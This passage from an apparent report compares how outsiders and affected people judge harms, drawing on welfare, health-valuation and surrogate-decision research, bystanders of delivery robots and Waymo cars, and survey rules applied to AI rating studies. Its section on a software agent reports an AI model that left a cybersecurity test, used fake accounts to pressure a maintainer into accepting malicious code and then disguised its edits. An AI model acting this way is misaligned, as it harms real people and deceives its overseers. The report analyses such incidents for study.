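The wording could explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Claimants answering for themselves read about "your" application, while non-claimants read about someone else in their city. But non-claimants who took the claimants' position also read about "your" application, and they were still more willing than real claimants to accept the AI program.

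Dong and colleagues' third study, of 800 Americans, half of them claimants, had less clear results. Participants each made 30 choices between pairs of AI programs. Non-claimants were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program that halved the wait than one that saved no time, while claimants were only 11 points more likely. When wrongful refusals rose by half, non-claimants were 64 points less likely to choose a program and claimants 58 points less likely. Claimants therefore cared less about speed than non-claimants did, and no more about wrongful refusals. Their reluctance in the first two studies may reflect a dislike of AI decisions as such, which a choice between two AI programs can't reveal.

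The two groups were also more evenly wrong about each other in this study. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed (by 8.2 percentage points) and accuracy (by 4.9). Claimants made no significant error about speed, but underestimated by 8.0 points how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. The study therefore gives weaker support to the idea that only non-claimants misunderstand the other group.

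The claimants, too, gave only stated preferences. Their answers did not affect when they were paid, and a person who cannot pay the rent while a claim is pending might value speed more than the same person would when filling in an online questionnaire. The study shows that outsiders misjudge what claimants say they want, which is only indirect evidence about the claimants' welfare.

### Patients and the public

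Outsiders underestimated an objection in the welfare studies, but in health surveys they more often exaggerate a harm. Many health services compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the years a patient can expect to live by a value between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health). Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, explains that these values usually come from members of the public who imagine having a condition, and that patients who have it tend to value their lives more highly.

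The time trade-off is one way to obtain the value. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a survey of people with a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. The patients imagined having ten years to live and said how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, which implies that ten years with a colostomy are worth eight and a half years without one, a value of 0.85.

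Suppose that members of the public would give up four years instead (an invented figure), for a value of 0.6. Curing 100 patients for ten years would then gain 400 quality-adjusted years by the public's values and 150 by the patients'. But extending the lives of 100 patients by ten years without curing them would gain 600 by the public's values and 850 by the patients'. The public's exaggeration makes a cure look more valuable and longer survival look less valuable. An error that seems generous to affected people in one decision may therefore hurt them in another.

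Brazier summarises a 2003 commentary by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, who give three groups of reasons for the gap. The public receives incomplete descriptions and focuses on the bad parts of a condition. Patients' standards for a good or bad rating may change after they fall ill. Patients also adapt to their circumstances, which outsiders often fail to predict.

Daniel Kahneman, whose lake study had worried the 1993 panel, saw the same kind of problem in health surveys as in contingent valuation. In a lecture published as *QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008), he argues that healthy people who value blindness are expressing how much they fear it. They are also subject to the focusing illusion, in which things seem more important while people are thinking about them. Kahneman and David Schkade found no difference in happiness between Californians and other people, but the question makes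 most Americans think of the climate, so they believe Californians are happier. Someone asked about a colostomy likewise imagines a patient who is thinking about it, while real patients spend most of the day thinking about other things.

A rater who watches a robot force a pedestrian to step aside is also looking only at a few unpleasant seconds of the pedestrian's morning, which the pedestrian may soon forget. Kahneman names chronic pain, depression and loud noise as exceptions that people adapt to poorly, because all three keep drawing their attention. A robot that beeps outside a bedroom every night may therefore be harder to get used to than one that is briefly in the way.

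Outsiders don't always rate a health condition as worse than people who have it do. *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders* (Baron, Asch and colleagues, 2003) found that the gap between the ratings of people with and without a disorder varied in size and direction. *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014), a notice from the health economics society ISPOR, reports that the gap depends on the health problem. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues, 2011) started from the hypothesis that most of the gap comes from the methods researchers use to measure health.

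Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether patients rate their own condition higher than outsiders do simply because they use the scale differently. They asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss. The two groups used the scale alike, but patients still rated their own illness as less severe, relative to the other items, than people without it did. The difference in opinion therefore seems real, at least for these illnesses.

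Outsiders can also miss differences between two bad outcomes. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of 82 articles on whose values to use, quotes an example from the 2003 commentary. Paralysis of one side of the body seems about equally terrible to a healthy person with or without the loss of speech, but being able to speak makes a large difference to a patient. Similarly, a rater may see two blocked pavements as equally bad when a wheelchair user can get past only one of them.

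### Mood, memory and what people would give up

The health research also shows that affected people give different answers depending on what researchers ask. Kahneman distinguishes decision utility, which economists infer from what people choose, from experience utility, which is how good or bad their lives feel as they live them. In the colostomy research, current patients, former patients and people who had never had a colostomy reported similar moods, but current patients said they would give up 18 months of life to be rid of their colostomy.

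For *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. According to Kahneman, former patients reported a loss about twice as large as current patients did. The former patients' valuations were close to those of people who had never had a colostomy. A developer who recruits raters because a robot once bothered them might therefore get answers close to the public's.

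In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman argue that economists should measure experience more directly instead of relying on what people want. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider doing the same in environmental economics, using a survey in which people reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt. This would avoid asking anyone to predict the effect of a change.

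Loewenstein and Ubel object that an increase in paraplegia would appear almost harmless under such a measure, because people's moods largely recover. People also care about what they are able to do, even if they seldom do it, and about what their lives mean. A pedestrian who has stopped using a street because of the robots may be cheerful on another street and still have lost something. In his lecture, Kahneman accepts that both kinds of measure matter and favours collecting several, since no single number can describe how good a state of health is.

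People may also misremember how bad an experience was. Kahneman describes two patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. One was in pain for eight minutes and the other for 22, with more time at every level of pain. But the first patient remembered the procedure as worse, because it ended at a painful moment. In another experiment, people held one hand in cold water for 60 seconds, and the other for 60 seconds plus another 30 while the water warmed by one degree. Up to 80 percent chose to repeat the longer trial. People seem to judge an episode largely by its worst moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. If a researcher asks a pedestrian about a whole walk, the answer may depend more on the worst and last encounters with robots than on the number of encounters.

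### How often relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious, a relative often has to make medical decisions. The law in most American states requires this surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates have usually known the patient for years and care about the outcome, so they should predict that choice better than a paid stranger would.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68 percent of the time. Several studies found that physicians did worse.

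Even this may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because they can often be right by guessing what nearly everybody wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, 96 percent of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted it, so the surrogates would have been right slightly more often if they had all predicted yes.

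Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The surrogates also said yes 97.5 percent of the time, so p_e is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. With p_o = 0.96, kappa is only 0.18. For a question about joining a clinical trial, where patients disagreed more, it was −0.02. Raters and pedestrians might also agree 96 percent of the time if most of the films show a collision or an empty street, but that would be little evidence of how well raters judge a close pass.

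Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the surrogate with a simple rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same situations. These situations were probably easier than most, and when a description gave no odds, the researchers had to judge whether it was hopeful. Still, the rule did as well as a relative without using any information about the individual, because it was based on what many people had said they would want for themselves.

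### Reasons not to defer to affected people

Even if outsiders are often wrong, the answers of affected people may not settle the matter, because these people may have adapted to something they should not have to accept. Philosophers give the example of a happy slave, who reports being content but still has an interest in freedom. Similarly, some pedestrians might no longer complain about robots because they have stopped expecting to walk in peace.

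Brazier describes how Menzel and colleagues tried to separate kinds of adaptation. Patients who acquire new skills, take up other activities or change their goals have improved their lives, and their higher ratings should count. Ratings are more suspect if patients deny how ill they are, forget what full health was like or merely expect less. A researcher who has only the rating can't tell which kind of adaptation produced it. For example, a pedestrian who has found a more pleasant route and one who has given up going out may both report that the robots no longer bother them.

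People who have adapted to a condition can still say that they would prefer a change, as the colostomy patients did despite their normal mood. Loewenstein and Ubel mention that many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years to have normal kidney function again. Asking people what they would sacrifice, as well as how they feel, reveals some losses that a mood survey misses. It won't reveal the losses of people who have forgotten that things could be better.

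Affected people may also answer strategically. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that people can gain by exaggerating when a system learns from their choices. Those who defend using the public's values in health make a similar argument about patients who want funding for their treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients tend to rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them.

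Loewenstein and Ubel tested the opposite suspicion, that patients claim to be happier than they are. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half heard that the call came from their clinic, and the rest only that it came from university researchers. Average satisfaction was the same in both groups. This is some evidence that the patients answered sincerely, but they had nothing to gain from their answers. Pedestrians who want robots off their street, or compensation for putting up with them, have a clearer reason to overstate the harm.

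A third objection is that people who know their own situation well may ignore the effects on everyone else. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred not to ride in one themselves. A manufacturer that followed only passengers' wishes would leave pedestrians to bear the risk, while following only pedestrians' wishes might neglect the passengers.

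Helgesson and colleagues separate how bad a condition is from who should decide what to do about it, much as Coyne separates evidence from authority. Taxpayers may be entitled to decide how a health service spends their money, but this doesn't make them better judges of life with a colostomy. On this view, passengers and pedestrians can each be the best source on their own losses, but neither group is entitled to settle the trade-off between them. Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are the more accurate source overall, mainly because they are better informed, but consider the question still open.

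### When closeness to the person helps

A related economics study of contingent valuation compared the validity and reliability of values stated by on-site users, off-site users and non-users of a natural resource (Whitehead, Blomquist and colleagues 1995, cited by Kling and colleagues). Such a comparison can show whether people give better answers about something they know, but it does not test proxy judgment, because every respondent states their own value.

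In the British welfare study, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that guesses were less biased among non-claimants who said they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits in the past or expected to claim soon. Similarly, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by default.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients beforehand helps surrogates predict their wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing treatment with the patient did not improve surrogates' accuracy. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study from the same review, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of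 older couples, cites evidence that such conversations only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the conversations could make surrogates more confident but no more accurate.

The instructions raters receive may matter more than how well they know the affected person. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives predicted patients' preferences better when researchers specifically told them to use the patient's standards. They also did better in extreme situations and when they had to choose one option. A developer can easily give a similar instruction by asking raters what the pedestrian would prefer instead of which film is better. This probably won't remove all of the error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding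 for a partner could not entirely put their own wishes aside, even though they believed the partner's wishes should decide.

Outsiders can also learn how people usually adapt. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people to recall good and bad events from their own past and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, they gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a second experiment on the same kinds of condition, the exercise did not significantly change how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would take, to avoid a disability.

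Menzel and colleagues conclude in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* that neither patients nor outsiders should be the only source of values. They argue that if the public's values are to guide spending, the public must first understand what patients report and how much adaptation influences those reports. For the welfare system, this could mean telling non-claimants how claimants had answered. If the agency told them the claimants' average for each question, they could correct their guesses at once, but the agency would already have the figures it wanted. Non-claimants' judgment would then be useful mainly for cases the survey of claimants had not covered.

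## Reports from bystanders where AI systems are in use

Researchers can survey benefit claimants or patients because they know whom to ask, but a company whose robots or software act among strangers usually has no list of the people affected. It learns about them from complaints, lawsuits, accident records and its own logs, and researchers sometimes observe them in the street. Much of this evidence is closer to revealed preference than questionnaire answers are, because complaining or stepping aside takes effort. The cases below also show what a rater would have noticed in a short recording of the same events.

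### Charging lots in Santa Monica

In November 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo began charging its cars at two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, California. *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Neighbours soon reported beeping from reversing cars, humming, flashing lights, workers talking at night and congestion in a nearby alley. A year later, the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and ordered them to close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept them open and sued the city, which sued back a week later. On 27 July 2026, a judge barred overnight operations until the case goes to trial.

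The order is preliminary, and Waymo appealed within days, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026). After hearing from both Waymo and residents, the judge found that the city had a reasonable probability of winning and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could charge its cars by day and still offer rides at night.

Raters would probably have missed the problem. A ten-second clip from one of these cars might show it reversing slowly out of a parking space while sounding a warning to anyone behind it, and most raters would approve. The clip would not show the person trying to sleep behind a bedroom wall. Some of the disturbance, such as the workers' voices, had nothing to do with driving, so no comparison of driving clips could have revealed it.

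The complaints were specific enough to act on. Waymo says it used software updates to reduce the beeping and switch off the lights during charging, and that it also put up barriers, changed the traffic flow and restricted vacuuming at night. The judge acknowledged attempts to reduce the disturbance but still granted the order. The Slovenian magazine Monitor reported in August that residents had quickly noticed an improvement (Monitor's *Waymovi samovozeči avtomobili preglasni, da bi se smeli polniti ponoči* (2026)). Residents who wanted the ban had a reason to report an improvement, but a change that people notice when the lots close at least suggests that the lots were the cause.

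Waymo and the city also disagree about whether Waymo was entitled to charge its cars around the clock. Waymo argues that its October 2023 permits explicitly allowed this, and that state law limits how far a city can interfere with charging stations. The city relies on nuisance law. The answer determines whether the neighbours' loss should be measured by their willingness to pay or their willingness to accept.

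### People who step aside

A pedestrian who has to walk around a delivery robot loses a few seconds, too little to sue over and usually too little to report. Pelikan and Cantarutti looked for this burden in video recordings of food delivery robots on public streets and found that passers-by continuously adjust where they walk to fit what the robot is doing. A related study, *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024), concludes that the robots are in effect "granted passage" by the work of the people around them.

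The researchers found this on film, so a recording can show it. But they were watching the pedestrians, while a rater comparing two deliveries is likely to watch the robot. Suppose that in one clip the robot drives straight on and three people walk around it, and in the other it slows down so that nobody has to move. In the first clip, the robot arrives sooner and its run looks smooth. A rater may credit the robot for what the pedestrians made possible, and a robot trained on such ratings would then learn to rely on people getting out of its way.

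Close analysis of selected recordings can show how people make room for robots, but not how often they do it or whether they mind. People also routinely make room for each other on crowded pavements. Pelikan and colleagues recommend studying robots throughout their deployment, and Brown, Pelikan and Broth have since used video analysis to study cleaning robots in transit spaces (*Walking with Robots*, 2026).

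Companies may know about bystanders without having a good way to hear from them. Dobrosovestnova (2024), in *What we learn on the streets*, reports on interviews with staff at Starship, a delivery robot company. One theme was "People not Users", because staff distinguished customers from the many other people the robots encounter. The research team could not reach the company through its public contact channels and eventually gained access through a shared acquaintance. A request for interviews differs from a complaint, but a pedestrian who wants to report a robot is unlikely to have such an acquaintance.

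In *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022) watched and questioned people who came across a cleaning robot at a train station. Most passers-by noticed the robot. About a third ignored it, and one in four changed their speed or direction to avoid it.

Stepping aside for a robot is a small revealed preference for making a detour over finding out what the robot does next. It doesn't show whether the person was frightened, polite or in a hurry. A person who walks straight on may be comfortable or may have trusted the robot to stop. Researchers can tell these cases apart by questioning people on the spot, in an intercept interview.

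A recording made for raters can easily leave out the station. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, participants judged robots from clips of 5 to 12 seconds. The clips showed a cleaning robot driving towards the viewer in a neutral hallway. Participants could see the robot's shape and speed, and a sketch compared its size with a man's, but the clips showed no one pulling a suitcase or running for a train.

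Observation and intercept interviews have an important advantage over complaints because they include people who were not bothered. If 200 people pass a robot and 50 swerve, a researcher knows that a quarter of them swerved. A researcher who has only 50 complaints can't tell whether the robot affected a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

The method also misses people who now use another entrance to avoid the robot, because they never pass the interviewer. The sample may therefore exclude those who mind the robot most. A commuter who meets the robot every morning may describe only the latest encounter unless the interviewer asks about the others.

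Researchers can also create the event they want to ask about. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) staged a robot getting stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles at three places over nine days, then observed and interviewed bystanders. Staging the event guarantees that there is something to observe, and the bystanders had not come to take part in an experiment. But the researchers changed the robot's design during the study in response to what they saw, so a difference between two places may come from the design rather than the people. Nine days is also too short to learn how people feel once the robot is no longer a novelty.

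### A software agent and a maintainer

Software agents can affect people who never see them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went outside the test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) considers the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm.

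In AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also states, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. These figures do not show how often such actions occur in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' usual safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, though it took unsanctioned actions in some runs without that mistake.

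AISI discovered the case when its own security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems three days after the behaviour began. The maintainer was already suspicious of the code, but fake accounts would have made it hard to know who was responsible or where to complain. AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users involved.

A rater who saw only a short excerpt could easily have approved of it, because a message asking a maintainer to look at a code change is routine. To recognise the problem, the rater would have to understand the code and know that the same agent was using several accounts. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so the project's page would have misled a rater who saw it only afterwards.

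The agent's full record, including its written reasoning, would give a rater much more information, but the reasoning can mislead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. A rater who believed this reasoning would conclude that there were no bystanders.

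Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. A model may therefore judge a harm correctly as a rater and still cause it as an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic reports that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays, according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

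AISI found no real-world harm, but the maintainer had to spend time dealing with the malicious code and the fake accounts, and an economist would count that time as a small loss. The finding is also weak evidence about the risk. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A register that lists only injuries or damage would leave out such near misses, including cases where a robot narrowly missed someone's heel.

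### What a complaint reveals

A complaint takes time and may achieve nothing. Suppose that it costs a person c, that they expect it to succeed with probability q, and that success would spare them a loss of L. If they think only of their own interest, they will complain when

$$qL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{c}{q}$$

A resident who values an evening at $40 and sees a one in ten chance of success will go to a council meeting to complain only if their loss is above $400. A neighbour who loses $300 will stay at home. A complaint is therefore good evidence of a substantial loss, while silence shows only that the loss is below $400. People may also complain on principle or because they enjoy an argument, so the rule doesn't hold for everyone.

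The number of complaints depends on the cost of complaining (c) and the chance of success (q) as well as on the harm. Suppose a residents' association writes the letter for its members, which reduces the cost to $10, and hires a lawyer, which doubles the chance of success to one in five. Its members will then complain about any loss above $50. If every household on two streets loses $300 but only one street has an association, every household on that street complains and none on the other does. A company that moved its robots to wherever complaints were fewest would send them to the street without an association, even though people there lose just as much.

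Complaints also have a free-rider problem, as the donations for the Montana streams did. Quiet nights benefit everyone on the street, including people who leave the complaining to others. In Santa Monica, the city reduced this problem by bringing the case itself.

A lawsuit makes speaking up harder, but it also tests the evidence more thoroughly, through cross-examination that raters don't face. A Santa Monica woman who works from home declared under oath that she had to adjust her sleep because of the lots. MyNewsLA's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court allowed Waymo's lawyers to question her and ordered her to hand over relevant documents. This may discourage other residents from coming forward, but it also gives the company a chance to find exaggerations, much as the 1993 panel expected defendants to challenge a survey at trial.

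People who don't know that an AI system affected them won't complain about it, however large c, q and L are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, and discovered it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

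Anthropic notified everyone affected, but an organisation that had noticed nothing in January could not have complained until it was told seven months later. AISI also checked its records after the July incident, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Logs can reveal harm that no bystander reports, but only if the developer keeps them, searches them and recognises what it finds. They also miss some harms, such as the fright a delivery robot gives a pedestrian.

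Bystanders can also notice harm without knowing its cause. If an AI program wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, that person may blame an official. Driverless taxis are easy to recognise, so neighbours may instead blame them for congestion that ordinary cars also cause, and complain about a parked taxi when they would have ignored a parked van.

Avoidance can reveal losses that nobody complains about. If people move away from the charging lots, or will rent there only at a discount, an economist could look for this by comparing rents nearby with rents a few streets away, before and after the lots opened. But rents would reflect only what people know when they sign the lease, and a tenant who can't afford to move may suffer without affecting rents.

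### Burdens that accumulate

In June 2026, residents of Westchester, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, complained that Waymo cars kept parking on their blocks at all hours (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). A clip of one of these cars would show it pulling up at the kerb and stopping. The residents would have the same complaint even if every car parked perfectly, because they object to how many cars come and how often.

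Official records sometimes show that a problem keeps recurring. Of Waymo's 83 tickets in Austin, Texas, 64 came from a single parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). A rater who saw one of these incidents might consider it trivial, but the total shows a pattern that the company could correct. However, tickets record only violations that somebody enforces, so they leave out legal parking, even when it annoys everyone on a street.

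The Bradley-Terry formula shows how hard it is to detect such burdens from ratings of single clips. Suppose a neighbour loses 0.02 units each time a reversing car beeps, and hears 200 beeps a night. If the losses simply add up, the neighbour loses 4 units a night, as much as each bystander lost from a close pass in the earlier example.

If all 4 units came from a single event, raters who fully understood the neighbour's loss would prefer a clip without that event 98.2 percent of the time, and ten comparisons would make this preference obvious. For one beep, the same raters would prefer the silent clip only 50.5 percent of the time. The developer would need about 40,000 comparisons for the difference from 50 percent to be twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With fewer comparisons, the developer could easily conclude that the beep doesn't matter.

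Collecting enough ratings would solve the problem only if losses add up in this way, and lost sleep probably doesn't. Suppose that each beep has a 1 percent chance of waking the neighbour, independently of the others. With n beeps, the chance of waking at least once is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

The chance is 87 percent with 200 beeps and 63 percent with 100. Removing the first hundred beeps therefore lowers it by 23 percentage points (before rounding), and removing the second hundred lowers it by 63. The harm from one beep depends on how many others there are that night, so a fixed score for a clip of a reversing car cannot be right for both a busy lot and a quiet one.

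This may be one reason partial measures can disappoint neighbours while closing at night satisfies them. If a company halves the number of beeps, the neighbour still wakes on most nights under these assumptions. The neighbour's loss may also grow over months, since Kahneman expects people not to get used to noise. A resident who rearranges her sleep around a charging lot is responding to all those nights together, and a developer could not represent them to a rater with a single clip.

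## What a rating study would have to show to speak for bystanders

Complaints and street interviews reveal harms that a film leaves out, but a company can't interview everyone its robots pass, so it will probably keep using remote raters for most judgments. Economists faced a similar problem when they used surveys to estimate losses they could not observe. They set out the conditions a survey must meet before anyone should trust it, and much of that advice also applies to ratings.

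### The economists' guidance since 1993

By 2011 researchers had carried out at least 7,500 stated preference studies, yet many reviewers continued to judge new ones by the 1993 panel's rules. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) offered an updated set of 23 recommendations, based on published research and written comments from more than two dozen people and groups. Three of its twelve authors, Boyle, Hanemann and the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau, had worked on the BP survey, so the guidance comes partly from people with a stake in the method.

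The 1993 rules were meant for American lawsuits over passive-use value. The new ones also cover health, other countries and choice experiments. Several requirements became looser as evidence accumulated:

- Researchers may use mail or internet surveys. Few had ever followed the panel's advice to interview people in person, and an interviewer's presence can influence answers. A review of 17 studies found only minor differences in value between internet surveys and other kinds.
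- A questionnaire no longer always needs a "no-answer" option, because people who choose it tend to vote no when it isn't there.
- Researchers may ask about willingness to accept where it is the right measure and they can ask about it credibly, for instance through a tax reduction.
- A referendum is suitable only where respondents would find one plausible.

Johnston and colleagues call a low response rate a poor indicator of bias, though the panel had treated it as a fault. They reason that bias depends on whether the people who didn't answer differ from those who did. A survey that reaches 40 percent of pedestrians can be accurate if the rest were just busy, but even reaching 80 percent can give badly wrong results if the rest now avoid the street.

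The largest change is in how to judge a survey. The panel had named five faults, any of which would make the findings unreliable. Under the 2017 guidance, reviewers should consider "the weight of the available evidence" and not let a single test decide. One reason is that economists still use data on people's purchases, which also fail some of these tests. This approach protects a good survey from dismissal over a minor failure, but it also makes a serious failure easier to excuse.

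In 2017, Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train published an edited book critiquing contingent valuation. Edward Leamer, who had sat on the 1993 panel, wrote one chapter with the consultant Josh Lustig. *Inferences from stated preference surveys* (Leamer and Lustig, 2017) models respondents, some of whom may ignore a programme's costs and others its benefits. Whitehead's *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* responds to the book chapter by chapter and outlines a longer reply.

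Raters could have the same habit. Suppose 60 percent look only at the gap between robot and pedestrian and always choose the wider pass, while 40 percent look only at the delivery time and always choose the faster one. A reward model trained on their choices would score the wider pass about 0.4 points higher, although no rater weighed the gap against the delay. The 60–40 split would stay the same even if the narrower gap shrank from 40 centimetres to 4.

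### What outsiders know about raters

People outside a company can apply such rules only if they know who the raters are and what instructions they receive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure items. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, including one on the instructions for people who produce training data and another on their pay, location and legal protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34. At least one company satisfied all of them, so full disclosure is possible.

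Anthropic used to publish more about its raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a 2022 paper from the company reported that all its raters lived in the United States, 68 percent were white, and about 80 percent were 45 or younger. For Claude 3, Anthropic described the workers' tasks and said that data work platforms manage them. It made a similar statement for Claude 4.

Academic researchers disclose more, but unevenly. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (*Who Annotates in NLP?*, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described rater recruitment for 90 percent of the tasks, but raters' language skills for only 24 percent. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that built a dataset. Researchers may have taken steps that they didn't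 report. However, the search favoured papers that emphasise human judgment, so reporting in the whole field may be worse.

Even when a paper describes recruitment, it may give little detail about the raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) mentions an aim to include raters with diverse backgrounds, but its account of recruitment gives no figures. *SocialPersona* (2026), which tests whether models can work out people's interests from their social media posts, used students at the researchers' own university. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) gives more detail, including the pay, age, sex and ethnicity of its 35 raters, and the researchers recruited extra men and people over 50 to balance the group. Most of the raters had teaching experience, which helps them judge a tutor's method but not know how a struggling pupil felt.

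Developers often check raters by mixing in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 people online, who earned a bonus if they got all of these questions right. The researchers picked pairs of answers in which a reward model gave one answer a more than 99.99 percent probability of being better. Such questions can reveal who is clicking at random, but they can't show whether a rater understands a hard case, because the researchers chose easy ones.

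Raters may also never see the worst material. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of ratings, the researchers removed potentially harmful, illegal and biased content before rating began. This spares the raters from seeing such content, but the ratings then contain little information about serious harm.

### The rules applied to ratings

The table sets out the main survey rules, what each would require of a rating study, and an example of published practice.

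| Rule for surveys | Equivalent for AI ratings | Published practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: choose respondents at random from everyone affected | Choose encounters at random and seek out the bystanders in them | *SocialPersona* used students from one university |
| Information: describe the present situation and the change | Show the bystander's view, with sound and what happened next | Papers released the raters' guidelines for 34 percent of tasks (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) |
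| Understanding: test the questionnaire on the people it is for | Ask raters what happened to the bystander and compare this with the bystander's account | Papers described raters' training for 19 percent of tasks (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) |
| Scope: check that values rise with the damage | Change only the severity of the harm or the number of people harmed | Average PluriHarms scores passed a weak version of this test |
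| Option not to answer: allow it where the topic calls for it | Offer "can't tell from this film" and keep those answers | Not a separate item among the 100 that Wan and colleagues checked |
| Reasons: ask why people voted as they did | Ask which effect on the bystander decided the rating | Papers often omit how researchers resolved disagreements (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) |
| Conservative choice: prefer the lower value | Lean towards the bystander's possible loss | *SocialPersona* told raters to accept only what the evidence directly supports |
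| Burden of proof: the survey's designers must show that it works | The developer must show that ratings match bystanders' reports | Outsiders have few tools to check how a company's stated goals shape its raters' work (Lambert) |

The economists' reason for dropping the no-answer option doesn't apply to ratings. In a survey about a coast, an undecided person who has to choose will usually vote no, which leaves things as they are and lowers the estimate. A choice between two films has no such default, so an undecided rater may pick either. If 30 percent of raters can't tell whether a pedestrian heard the robot, the developer learns that it should ask the pedestrian. It loses this information if it discards their "can't tell" answers.

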